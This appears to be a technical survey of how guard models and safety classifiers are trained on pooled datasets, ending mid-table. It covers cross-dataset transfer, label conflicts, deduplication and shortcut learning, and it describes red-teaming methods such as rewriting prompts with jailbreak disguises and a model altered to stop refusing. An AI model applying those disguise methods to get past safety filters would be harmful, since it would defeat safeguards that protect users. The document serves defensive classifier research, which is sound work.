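# Training safety classifiers on datasets pooled from several sources

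## What pooling is meant to fix, and how to tell whether it has

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt sent to a chatbot, or the chatbot's response, as harmful or harmless. Companies use these classifiers to filter prompts and responses, and researchers use them to score safety tests. A classifier built by fine-tuning a language model is called a guard model. A classifier that does well on the dataset it was trained on often does much worse on another. The usual remedy is pooling, or training on several datasets at once. Pooling raises scores, but it is harder to tell whether it makes the classifier better on text from a dataset outside the pool.

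*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) splits the classifier's job into three tasks: detecting whether the user wants something harmful (prompt harm), whether the chatbot's answer contains it (response harm), and whether the chatbot declined to help (refusal). To show why refusal needs its own label, the paper gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. If one chatbot explains the command and another declines because it won't help with violence, both replies are harmless, so a response-harm label can't distinguish the good answer from the needless refusal.

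People train all of these on labelled examples, each a piece of text with the correct verdict attached. For each example, the classifier outputs a probability that the text is harmful, and training adjusts the model's parameters to push that probability towards the label. A threshold, often 0.5, later turns the probability into a verdict. A guard model writes its verdict as text. Rao and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on 86,759 items to read a prompt and a response and produce all three labels. Training never supplies the reason an item is harmful, so the model can learn to use any regularity in the training text that predicts the label.

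The labelled text comes from a few kinds of source, here with invented and harmless examples:

- Red-team prompts, which people write on purpose to provoke bad behaviour: "You are a pirate with no rules. How do I pick a lock?"
- Moderation data, meaning posts from a website with a moderator's or annotator's label: "Worst referee I have ever seen."
- Real user chats: "why does my login page keep reloading"
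- Synthetic text, which a language model writes to order: "How do I kill the lights on a stage?"

Recent pools such as WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 combine several of these.

### Why a classifier fails on a new dataset

Rao and colleagues scored seven moderation systems on five public sets of prompts. OpenAI's moderation API, a hosted classifier, came first on OpenAI's own test set and last on each of the other four. Differing definitions explain some of that result, since the API labels toxicity and the other test sets cover harm more broadly. But such differences are part of the difficulty of applying a classifier to a new dataset.

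An older experiment shows the drop more starkly. Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of nine English datasets and tested it on all the others. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags). F1 often fell by more than half on the other datasets. A classifier trained on 143,614 Wikipedia comments scored 0.054 on reader comments from a newspaper, while one trained on 730 of the newspaper's comments scored 0.816.

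That second number is somewhat suspect. If a share *p* of a dataset is harmful, a classifier that flags everything has precision *p* and recall 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1+*p*). The newspaper set is 62.7% toxic, so flagging everything would score about 0.77. The 730 comments raised the score only a little above that. The Wikipedia classifier had trained on text that was only 10% harmful, and it almost certainly missed nearly all of the toxic newspaper comments.

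Datasets differ in topic as well as in their share of harmful items. In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) searched OLID, a set of 14,100 tweets labelled for offensiveness, and got 55 hits for a list of sexist terms and 567 for a list of racist terms. Most of the data seemed to be about politics, and a classifier trained on it has very few examples of sexism to learn from.

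Labelling rules differ too, sometimes in ways that nobody wrote down. *Merging datasets for aggressive text identification* (Fortuna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of Facebook comments in which "Nonsense" was labelled overtly aggressive and "No respect for him now" was labelled non-aggressive. A classifier that fits those labels well will appear to make mistakes on datasets labelled by different rules.

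Differences in style may be the most dangerous, because a classifier can exploit them without anyone noticing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets of attacks on language models and ordinary prompts, and trained a separate classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time. Several of the datasets contain only malicious text, and several others only benign text. A safety classifier can label text from these datasets correctly by recognising its source. For example, it could learn to treat anything that looks like an office email as harmless and anything that looks like a long role-play as an attack.

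Pooling sources might help in two ways. First, a pool of sexist tweets, political insults and jailbreaks covers more topics than any one of those sources. Second, pooling may make the classifier rely less on features that predict the label in only one source. Karan and Šnajder give the example of "moron", which is abusive nearly everywhere, and "fruit", which is harmless except where people use it as a slur. In a pool, the evidence that "moron" signals abuse adds up across sources, while the evidence that "fruit" does is diluted.

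They also examined a classifier's weights to see this happen. When trained only on tweets about racism and sexism, the classifier gave some of its highest weights to "models", "prove" and "adorable", presumably because of how the tweets were collected. When they added a dataset of aggressive posts and let the classifier share some weights across both datasets, the highest shared weights were almost all for general insults.

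The dilution only works if the sources don't all pair the accidental feature with the same label. If every harmful source in a pool consists of long role-plays and every harmless one of short emails, adding more sources of both kinds won't make length a weaker predictor of the label.

### Pooling gain and remaining gap

The evidence that a pool works is usually an in-pool score, which is the score on unseen examples from a source that also supplied training data. A high in-pool score is compatible with everything Fomin found. Learning more requires leaving a source out of training and testing the classifier on it.

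Write *s*(*T*, *D*) for the score on dataset *D* of a classifier trained on *T*, and let *S* be the set of sources in the full pool, including *D*. Then two differences matter:

$$\text{pooling gain} = s(S \setminus \{D\},\, D) - \max_{A \in S \setminus \{D\}} s(A,\, D)$$

$$\text{remaining gap} = s(S,\, D) - s(S \setminus \{D\},\, D)$$

The pooling gain is how much better a classifier trained on the pool without *D* performs on *D* than one trained on the best single source in that pool. The remaining gap is how much better the pooled classifier would have performed on *D* if its training data had included *D*.

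The score can be F1 or AUC. AUC is the chance that a random harmful example gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on a threshold or on the share of harmful items. If F1 drops sharply on a new dataset while AUC stays high, the classifier still ranks the items well and the threshold is in the wrong place, which is easy to fix. A drop in AUC is more serious because it means the ranking itself is worse, and moving the threshold can't fix that.

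In an invented example with three datasets, A, B and C, all scores are measured on C. Training on A alone gives 0.70, on B alone 0.74, on A and B together 0.80, and on all three 0.94. The pooling gain over B, the better single source, is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06, and the remaining gap is 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14. Pooling A with B therefore achieves 30% of the 0.20 total improvement from B alone to the pool that includes C.

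Only the score of A+B has to change for the same experiment to support a quite different claim about pooling (these numbers are invented too):

| Score of A+B on C | Pooling gain | Remaining gap | What pooling did to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.01 | removed it |
| 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.14 | reduced it |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.19 | moved it to C |

The conclusion in the last row, that pooling only moves the failure, is justified only if repeating the test with A left out, and then with B left out, also gives a gain near zero and a large gap each time. If only C shows this pattern, C may just be an odd dataset.

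The pooling gain uses a demanding baseline, because it picks the best single source after looking at the results on C. Someone who has to choose before seeing C might well pick A, and if B turns out to be better, a pool that only ties with B is still an improvement for that person. But A+B usually contains more examples than either source alone, so some of the gain may come from having more data. The remaining gap won't always close, even for a very good classifier. If C's annotators label something as harmful that the annotators of A and B let pass, the classifier can't learn that difference from A or B.

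Many papers report only one of the two quantities. Fomin's main comparison measures the remaining gap. The AUC is 0.996 when the test prompts come from datasets in the training pool and 0.912 when they come from a dataset the classifier has never seen, a difference of 0.084. Because the comparison leaves out the best single source, it's impossible to tell from the 0.912 whether pooling helped at all. Other papers compare a pool with single sources but never measure the gap, a practice that began in work on abusive language before guard models existed.

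### Pooling in abusive-language research

Fortuna and colleagues made an early attempt at pooling for a 2018 competition on classifying text as overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or non-aggressive. The organisers supplied 12,000 Facebook comments for training. The team added comments from a Wikipedia dataset of about 170,000, after converting its toxicity labels to aggression labels by hand. Average F1 rose from 0.5259 to 0.5288 on the Facebook test set, but the extra data made results worse on the development set, which also came from Facebook. A change this small and inconsistent is hard to distinguish from no change. Pooling also gave slightly better results on posts from another platform. This is better evidence that pooling helped, although the team never trained on the Wikipedia data alone.

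*Merging Datasets for Hate Speech Classification in Italian* (Nunes, Fortuna and Bonavita, 2018) combined a Facebook dataset with a Twitter dataset. It found that classifiers needed training data from the same network as the test data to perform well, and that adding data from the other network improved performance further.

Karan and Šnajder got similar results with a method that treats the sources unequally by design. It keeps three copies of every word feature, one shared by both datasets and one private to each, so the classifier can learn that a word matters in only one of them. Adding the aggression dataset to the tweets about racism and sexism raised F1 on those tweets from 0.680 to 0.730, the largest improvement in the study. For six of the nine datasets, at least one partner dataset gave a statistically significant improvement. On the newspaper comments, every partner lowered F1,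 from 0.816 to between 0.605 and 0.775. All of these are in-pool scores, because training always included the training portion of the dataset under test. A second source can therefore help a classifier on its home dataset. On text from a third dataset, the classifier could use only the shared copies of the features, and nobody tested that.

Swamy and colleagues asked about transfer without any pooling. They took four Twitter datasets, three of them known by their creators' names and the fourth being OLID, and reduced all the labels to abusive or not. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on each one. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for the abusive class with the F1 for the harmless class:

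| Trained on (share abusive) | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (26%) | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson (77%) | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta (32%) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID (33%) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The failure is real, but its size varies widely between datasets. Classifiers transfer poorly to and from the Waseem and Hovy tweets, which are mostly about sexism, but those trained on Davidson or OLID lose almost no performance on Founta. Swamy and colleagues conclude that datasets with a larger share of abusive items transfer better. Their table supports this only weakly. Davidson is the only dataset with a high share, and it is clearly the best outside training set for just one test set, Waseem and Hovy. On OLID, training on Founta works better than training on Davidson,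 even though Founta has less than half the share of abusive tweets. Davidson also differs from the others in how its creators collected and labelled it, so something other than the share may explain how well it transfers. Swamy and colleagues call merging datasets a "promising solution" but do not test it.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) tested pooling in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, using 13 hate-speech datasets restricted to English tweets. Their best model was TimeLMs, a language model with extra training on Twitter text. Fine-tuned on the whole pool, it averaged a macro-F1 of 70.7 out of 100 over twelve test sets, compared with 61.0 for the best single source. To control for quantity, they also fine-tuned it on a sample of the pool the same size as that single source, about 1,150 tweets, and it still averaged 64.0.

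For each of the twelve test sets, the pool contained training data from the same dataset, so these gains may not come from combining sources. One test set accounts for half of the pool's lead in the average. It covers prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 746 of its 767 tweets are hateful. The best single source, a set of racist and sexist tweets, scored 9.8 there, and the pool scored 68.0. On five of the twelve test sets, the single source did better than the full pool, sometimes only slightly, with about a fiftieth of the data.

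Antypas and Camacho-Collados also built a small test set from outside the pool, using tweets from International Women's Day and the international day against homophobia in 2022. On this set, training on the full pool beat training on the best single source for three of the five models, tied for one and lost for one. Training on small samples from the pool beat both for all five. RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, scored 78.3 when trained on 1,146 sampled tweets and 56.2 when trained on the full 58,213.

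The gain may have come from class balance rather than from the variety of the pooled sources, because the small samples were balanced between hateful and harmless tweets and the single sources weren't. One annotator labeled the test set, and it contains only 20 hateful tweets, so a single tweet changes recall by five points. No tweets from that set were used in training, so there is no in-pool score to compare with the 78.3, and the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

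## Choosing and combining the sources

The builders of a pooled dataset first list the situations the classifier will have to handle. They then find or write a source for each situation, add harmless text that resembles the harmful text, remove duplicates and record where each item came from. Rao and colleagues describe doing most of this for WildGuardTrain, the training portion of WildGuardMix.

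They needed verdicts on prompts, responses and refusals. They wanted some prompts in plain words, which the paper calls vanilla, and some adversarial prompts, which disguise a request to get it past a chatbot's safety training. They also wanted harmful and harmless examples of both. Existing datasets covered adversarial prompts thinly, so language models wrote most of WildGuardTrain:

| Part of WildGuardTrain | Items | Share |
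|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts, each with a response | 35,642 | 41.1% |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 36,237 | 41.8% |
| Complex-response items | 3,501 | 4.0% |
| Real user prompts | 1,888 | 2.2% |
| Annotator-written prompts | 9,491 | 10.9% |
| Total | 86,759 | 100% |

Real chatbot users wrote only 2.2% of the items, although the finished classifier will presumably be used mostly on prompts like theirs. Rao and colleagues concede that synthetic text may not match what people type, and that their sample of real prompts is too small to cover every situation.

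### Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes

For the harmful vanilla prompts, the team chose 13 kinds of harm in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. They manually listed narrower topics under each kind, such as body shaming under stereotypes. They then asked GPT-4 for realistic requests about one topic at a time, because a narrow topic gives more varied results than a broad heading.

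GPT-4 also wrote harmless vanilla prompts. Some discuss a sensitive subject in an acceptable way, and others only look dangerous. The team took categories for the second kind from XSTest, a public test of whether chatbots refuse too much. One prompt asks for Captain Ahab's social security number, which is harmless because Ahab is a character in *Moby Dick*. Another asks how to build a bridge in business relationships. Without prompts like these, a classifier can do well on its own pool just by reacting to alarming words.

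The team made the adversarial prompts by rewriting vanilla ones, using a method called WildTeaming. They searched two public collections of real chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for suspicious requests, and had GPT-4 separate what each user wanted from how the user had disguised it. They then rewrote each vanilla prompt to use between two and seven of these disguises, chosen at random.

The synthetic data contains 15,778 harmful adversarial prompts and 15,750 harmless ones disguised in the same way, so an elaborate framing is almost useless for predicting the label.

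The synthetic vanilla prompts are much less balanced, with 16,513 harmful and 6,017 harmless. The annotator-written prompts offset some of this, since 7,361 of the 9,491 are harmless. But 6,000 of those are ordinary requests for help, and they come from a different source. A classifier could still do somewhat better by recognising who wrote a plainly worded prompt, because 73% of GPT-4's are harmful, compared with 22% of the annotators'.

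### Responses

Rao and colleagues generated responses to 17,821 of the synthetic prompts by sending them to GPT-3.5 and seven open models, with an added instruction either to comply or to refuse. They kept one compliance and one refusal for each prompt, which makes 35,642 prompt-response pairs. Because every prompt appears with both kinds of response, the classifier can't identify a refusal from the prompt alone.

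The team added the complex-response items later, after training a classifier on an early version of the pool and finding that it often misclassified replies that help the user but include a warning or caveat. They used GPT-4 to write more replies of this kind, along with matching refusals. Because GPT-4's safety training makes it refuse harmful requests, they used the other models to write replies that fully comply with such requests. The finished set has 1,167 refusals, 1,167 compliances and 1,167 prompts without a response.

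This is a sensible way to find a gap in a pool, but it only finds mistakes on text the builders happen to test. The early classifier made most of its errors on XSTest-style prompts, and most of the new replies answer prompts in that style.

### Removing duplicates

Language models repeat themselves, and public datasets copy from one another. A common check breaks each text into short overlapping sequences of words and measures how many sequences two texts share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of three-word sequences in two prompts, their Jaccard similarity is

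$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"How do I open a jar of honey" and "How do I open a jar of jam" each contain six such sequences. They share five of the seven different sequences, so their similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71. Rao and colleagues set the limit for their harmful vanilla prompts at 0.5, which would remove one of these two. They used MinHash, which estimates the similarity quickly enough for large collections.

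The check compares only wording, so "What's the trick to getting the lid off the honey?" scores zero against both prompts even though it means much the same thing.

A low average overlap can also hide many duplicates between two sources. In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) merged 13 public datasets into a pool called GuardEval. They compared the training items with the test items, found 135 prompts and 67 responses that were near-duplicates, and removed them from the test data. They also report a mean overlap between sources of 0.23%, which they call negligible. If that figure is an average over all 78 pairs of sources, it could result from one pair overlapping by 18% and the others not overlapping at all.

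### Aegis 2.0

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, built a smaller pool at the chip company NVIDIA and reused existing prompts instead of generating new ones. They took them from four collections:

- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations between hired workers and chatbots
- Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreak prompts found online
- AART, short for AI-assisted red-teaming, which uses a language model to write test prompts
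- Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible chatbot should decline

Ghosh and colleagues' dataset includes synthetic prompts from AART. Their claim that it draws potentially harmful prompts from real-world interactions, unlike datasets with synthetic prompts, is therefore only partly true.

The pool has 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with responses. Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open model with little safety training, wrote 12,168 of the responses. It complied with so many harmful requests that the data contained too few refusals. The team therefore had a second model, Gemma-2-27B, write another 5,200 responses that instead refuse outright, explain the possible consequences, or offer a different kind of help.

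Aegis 2.0 varies less than this list of sources suggests. One team of annotators judged all of the conversations under one set of rules, so the four collections differ in how people or models wrote the prompts but hardly at all in what counts as harmful. The classifier therefore doesn't have to learn from contradictory labels, but it learns only one view of where harm begins. Merging four separately labelled datasets would expose it to four views and to more contradictions.

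### Larger pools

Later teams often began with these two datasets. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combined all of WildGuardTrain with three other datasets: BeaverTails, which contains questions and answers with human labels; Aegis 1.0, the predecessor of Aegis 2.0; and ToxicChat, which consists of real prompts to a public chatbot demo. The resulting dataset, GuardReasonerTrain, has 127,544 items, of which 68% come from WildGuardTrain, 21% from BeaverTails, 8% from Aegis 1.0 and 2% from ToxicChat.

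Liu and colleagues added reasoning to the prompts in the four datasets instead of writing new prompts. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, its response if there was one, and the correct labels, and asked for the reasoning that leads to those labels. They then trained the guard model to write out such reasoning before giving its verdict. The 460,659 reasoning steps give the model more to learn from each item, but they don't cover any situation missing from the datasets.

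In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) combined new examples with existing datasets to build Roblox Guard 1.0 for the online games company Roblox. They argued that reusing prompts from existing datasets limits variety, especially for a platform with its own rules. So they gave a language model Roblox's policy document, asked it for adversarial prompts covering every category in the document, and collected responses from three other models. This produced 173,831 examples. The other 210,402 came from Aegis, WildGuardTrain and BeaverTails.

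The argument for fresh prompts is reasonable, but the method relies on a single seven-billion-parameter model to write the prompts for 45% of the pool. Although the policy document ensures that these prompts cover many subjects, their style probably varies much less.

GuardSet, the pool with the most sources, draws on more than 55 public datasets (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*). It contains about 208,000 queries, 200,314 of them for training. Many of the datasets have nothing to do with safety, and the harmless part of the pool consists largely of school maths, trivia, programming tasks and general instructions. That part also includes 9,200 items with typing errors and similar noise, so that the guard model learns not to treat messy text as suspicious.

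| Pool | Sources | Size | What language models wrote for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTrain | Synthetic data, real chats and annotator-written prompts | 86,759 | Most prompts and all responses |
| Aegis 2.0 | 4 prompt collections | 34,248 | All responses |
| GuardReasonerTrain | 4 datasets | 127,544 | Reasoning for every item |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 3 public datasets and 3 synthetic sets | 384,233 | 173,831 prompt-response pairs, and explanations for about two-thirds of all examples |
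| GuardSet | Over 55 public datasets | About 208,000 | An explanation for every item |

The number of sources is a poor guide to how varied the data is. The GuardSet training list has 53 entries, but some datasets appear more than once, for example in an ordinary version and a version with added noise. Only 17 entries are for harmful data, and one dataset, WildJailbreak, supplies 70,000 of the 103,704 harmful items.

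### Shared ancestors

Nearly all of these pools include HH-RLHF data, usually through another dataset. In WildGuardTrain, 9,248 of the 9,491 annotator-written prompts come from HH-RLHF. Rao and colleagues took 3,099 prompts from the training set of Aegis 1.0, which they describe as made up of HH-RLHF prompts. Nandwana and colleagues say that the prompts in BeaverTails also derive from HH-RLHF.

This makes GuardReasonerTrain look considerably less diverse. Liu and colleagues added 40,785 items to WildGuardTrain, and 37,984 of them (93%) came from BeaverTails and Aegis 1.0. If the two descriptions above are right, nearly all of the added items use prompts from a collection that WildGuardTrain had already sampled. Some of the Aegis prompts may well be in the pool twice. Only the 2,801 ToxicChat items clearly have a different origin, and they come from the organisation that published LMSYS-Chat-1M,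 one of the two chat collections used in WildGuardTrain.

How much an overlap like this matters depends on whether the classifier judges prompts or responses. BeaverTails has responses from Alpaca-7B, a model that Rao and colleagues didn't use, so a response classifier can learn from new responses to repeated prompts. A prompt classifier gains little from a repeated prompt unless the new label differs from the old one.

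Datasets can also share a method without sharing any text. WildJailbreak comes from the team that created WildTeaming, so its adversarial prompts and those in WildGuardTrain draw on similar collections of disguises. GuardEval includes both datasets. A search for duplicates would probably miss this connection, because the random rewriting leaves few word sequences in common. Adding one dataset to the other provides more examples but few new kinds of disguise. If a classifier is trained on one and tested on the other, the test will also be easier than it appears.

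For each item, builders need to record the source dataset's name and version, the collection that first contained the prompt, and the model that wrote the response. The dataset's name alone can mislead. "BeaverTails" refers to 27,186 examples in GuardReasonerTrain and 99,481 in Roblox's pool, because Liu and colleagues used a smaller release for GuardReasonerTrain. "Aegis" refers to version 1.0 in GuardReasonerTrain and version 2.0 in Roblox's pool. Liu and colleagues also give download locations for five seed datasets but training counts for only four.

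### How assembly goes wrong

Every source in GuardSet's training list is either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, which is a more serious problem than its repeated entries. A classifier can therefore label most of the items correctly by recognising their source, the shortcut that Fomin's experiment exposed.

Huang and colleagues list WildJailbreak only under harmful headings and Aegis 2.0 only as a source of toxic prompts, although both also contain harmless prompts. WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts would have been ideal look-alikes. Huang and colleagues may also have mislabeled some of their test data. They list all 1,725 prompts from WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix, as harmless, but Rao and colleagues count 810 harmful prompts in that set.

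Their training results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. After extensive fine-tuning on labelled examples, the model flagged more harmless prompts. The team then trained it further by rewarding correct verdicts. When the harmless data at that stage resembled the earlier harmless data, the model got nearly perfect rewards in training but became worse on harmless test prompts. So they required some harmless datasets that the model hadn't yet seen. The final model was right on 95% of the harmless test items, which include 2,286 real prompts from ToxicChat, so the new datasets may have reversed much of the decline.

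The models that generate responses can create the same shortcut. In Aegis 2.0, every response by Gemma-2-27B is meant to be a safe refusal or redirection, while Mistral's responses are mixed. A classifier could learn to label replies safe because they match Gemma's style, whatever their content. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their pool depends too heavily on one response model and needs more.

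Even when responses come from several models, knowing which model wrote a response helps to predict its label if the models behave differently. For each generated prompt, Nandwana and colleagues collected responses from Llama and Mistral models and from a Qwen model that had been altered to stop it refusing. In their dataset, 77% of the Qwen examples and 74% of the Mistral examples are harmful, compared with 45% of the Llama examples. Rao and colleagues largely avoid this problem for refusals by using the same group of models to write both the refusals and the non-refusals.

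Some harms are missing from datasets because nobody listed them as categories. WildGuardTrain's 13 categories include none for the sexual abuse of children, and Ghosh and colleagues found that this subject and suicide were poorly represented in WildGuardMix. About a third of its harmful adversarial items are in a catch-all category called "other harms", so the category counts can't show what those items cover. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators describe a harm in their own words when no category applied. This added nine categories, including malware, fraud and unauthorised advice, to their original 12. But they still had too few examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors, and were collecting more.

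The gap can be much larger when a classifier has to enforce a company's own rules. Roblox's policy covers requests for donations, attempts to direct users to other platforms and discussion of political figures. On a test set built around that policy, the original WildGuard model has an F1 of 15.1%, compared with 79.6% for Roblox Guard 1.0. Much of the difference must come from the rules themselves, since talking about a politician isn't harmful under most definitions. A pool of publicly available safety datasets is unlikely to contain many examples labelled by such rules, however many datasets it includes.

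Licences can rule a source out even when it fills a gap. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a dataset that companies could use commercially, so they excluded WildGuardMix because GPT-4 had generated about 85% of its training data. They also excluded BeaverTails and ToxicChat because of how the models that wrote the responses were trained. The BeaverTails model was trained on text from OpenAI's models, and the ToxicChat model was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations with its own restrictions. A licence check therefore has to cover what the response models were trained on as well as where the prompts came from.

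NVIDIA's legal department cleared the four prompt collections that became Aegis 2.0. Excluding three other datasets made the pool usable for companies, but two of those datasets had also taken prompts from HH-RLHF, one of the four collections, so the pool still shares a source with them.

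## Making labels from different sources agree

Two sources can give opposite labels to almost the same prompt. For example, one source's annotators might label "How can someone get into a locked car?" harmful because a thief might ask it, while another's label "how do you get into a locked car" harmless because most people who ask have lost their keys.

If the classifier can't tell which source a prompt comes from, training averages the two rules. Suppose A contributes *n*<sub>A</sub> prompts like this, all labelled harmful, and B contributes *n*<sub>B</sub>, all labelled harmless. If *p* is the probability of harm that the classifier outputs for them, their training loss is

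$$-n_A \log p - n_B \log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at *p* = *n*<sub>A</sub>/(*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>). With 300 prompts from A and 100 from B, *p* is 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 turns that into a verdict of harmful. A has simply outvoted B.

When two sources label by different rules, a classifier that can tell the sources apart can do better by learning both rules and applying each to text in the matching style. Fomin's source-guessing classifier suggests that sources are often easy to tell apart. The classifier then scores very well on test items from the pool, because each item follows its own source's rule. But the label it gives a prompt from a third source may depend on which of the two sources the prompt's capitalization and punctuation resemble more.

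Real datasets conflict in this way. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team (2025) compared several guard models on public test sets and found that WildGuard's verdicts fit the labels of Aegis 1.0 well but were too strict for OpenAI's moderation test set. The conflicts were worse for prompts than for responses. The team suggests this is because some dataset builders let borderline prompts through and trust the chatbot to answer safely, while others want to stop such prompts before the chatbot sees them.

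### Keeping the original labels

The simplest choice is to leave every label unchanged. This takes no extra work, introduces no new errors and preserves the annotators' judgments, but it also preserves every contradiction between sources. Adding written reasoning for each label, as in GuardReasonerTrain, doesn't resolve these contradictions, because conflicting labels will lead to opposing arguments.

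A more promising approach keeps the labels but adds each source's rule to the input. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model whose input has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question, and the text to judge. The locked-car prompt can then be labeled harmful under a strict instruction and harmless under a lenient one without contradiction. The developers wrote separate instructions for each dataset: strict for jailbreaks, moderate for general safety and hate speech, and lenient for data about response quality. They converted public datasets into 45.2 million text samples this way.

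They also paired the same harmful text with different questions. A message about setting fire to a house while people sleep is labelled "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a related category. Because the label changes with the question, a classifier can no longer predict it just by recognising where the message came from.

The instructions could still reveal the source. Each dataset's instructions come from its own set of paraphrases, so the model might treat a phrase about "adversarial and multilingual content" as the name of a dataset. There are also only three levels of strictness for so many datasets, so two datasets with moderate instructions can still have conflicting labels. Someone has to choose the instruction for a new source, although that seems better than letting the model's strictness depend on writing style.

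*Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 84.9% on text safety benchmarks and 91.3% on a test of how well the model follows unfamiliar policies. The policy test used a separately designed list of harms and different language models to write the examples, but it generated contrasting pairs by the same method as the training data. Both scores are for the whole recipe, including 4.4 million synthetic samples, so they don't isolate the effect of the instructions. *SingGuard* (2026) similarly gives its guard model the policy currently in force and adds training examples in which a different policy changes the correct label.

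### Mapping categories onto one taxonomy

Most datasets sort harms into named categories, and builders can match these names across sources to make a shared list, or taxonomy. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* for GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 samples from nine datasets. For example, they merged WildGuardMix's "violence and physical harm" with BeaverTails' "violence, aiding and abetting". This produced 19 categories, which they reduced to 15 by combining pairs that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

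Mapping each source's categories to a shared set takes little work and is easy for others to inspect. It also lets a builder see which harms the pooled data lacks. But categories with similar names can cover different content, and some categories have no counterpart.

Ghosh and colleagues matched the Aegis 2.0 categories to OpenAI's to score their classifier's choice of category. Aegis 2.0 has a category for profanity and OpenAI's list doesn't, so they accepted "profanity" as a match for four OpenAI categories: sexual content, hate, harassment and graphic violence. This is a reasonable way to score a category that overlaps with others, but it would be a poor way to merge training data, because a friendly message full of swearing may be harmful under Aegis 2.0 and still fall under none of OpenAI's categories.

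Reducing every label to harmful or harmless avoids having to match category names, but it hides differences in what each source counts as harmful. It can also hide outright mistakes. For GuardSet, Huang and colleagues reduced all the labels to two classes and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write an explanation for each item. GPT-4o-mini then discarded items whose label and explanation disagreed, and people checked a sample.

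The automatic check wouldn't reliably catch an error like the apparent mislabelling of WildGuardTest. If a mapping error labels a harmful prompt "harmless" and DeepSeek-R1 writes a plausible defence of that label, the defence will still agree with the label.

### Relabelling with one judge

Mo and colleagues decided that mapping alone left too many mismatches, so they relabelled every item. Many builders now do this with a language model, because it can apply one definition to hundreds of thousands of items. The pooled labels become more consistent, but they follow the model's definition of harm. If the model labels questions about locked cars as harmful, the classifier will learn to do the same from every source, including those whose annotators disagreed with the model.

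WildGuardTrain's labels come from more than one judge. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the synthetic items for prompt harm, response harm and refusal, and recategorised items that didn't match the label they were written to have. A model told to refuse sometimes answers anyway, and without this step that answer would have been labelled a refusal.

The team then had people label 500 of these items. GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' majority vote 92% of the time for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. For response harm, GPT-4 and the annotators differed on about 90 of the 500 items, which is a lot for labels used to train a classifier.

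Some of that is probably disagreement among people. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuardTest, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal. The order is the same as in the GPT-4 audit, with refusal the easiest task and response harm the hardest. A definition of refusal is fairly easy to apply, but people who read the same policy can still disagree about whether an answer gives enough detail to be dangerous.

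The audit didn't cover the real user prompts. Rao and colleagues labelled those with OpenAI's moderation API and considered further filtering and auditing unnecessary. This is hard to justify, because in their own tests the API had an F1 of 25.4% on ToxicChat and 12.1% on the prompts in WildGuardTest. Nearly half of the WildGuardTest prompts are harmful, so an F1 of 12.1% means that the API found at most about one in seven of the harmful ones.

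WildGuardTrain contains 944 real user prompts that the API labeled harmless. Some of them are very likely harmful by the definition used for the rest of the pool. The 944 prompts make up only about 1% of the items, so wrong labels among them can't affect the classifier much overall, but they are half of the pool's real user prompts.

### The jury in Aegis 2.0

Ghosh and colleagues relied on people for most of their labels. At least three annotators from a team of 12 judged each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. To keep the work manageable, they gave one label to each whole conversation instead of labelling the prompt and the response separately.

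That saved effort but left the responses without labels of their own. If a conversation is safe, its response must be too. If the conversation is unsafe, the response might be dangerous, or it might be a polite refusal to a dangerous request. The team gave these unsafe conversations to a jury of three language models, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B, and took the majority verdict on the response. (It chose these jurors by how well their labels correlated with WildGuard's, which complicates later tests of transfer to WildGuard's data.)

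An ablation, meaning an experiment that removes one component and retrains, measured how much the jury mattered. It compared jury labels with conversation labels in a classifier trained without the synthetic refusals and the finer harm categories:

| Test (F1) | Jury labels | Conversation labels |
|---|---|---|
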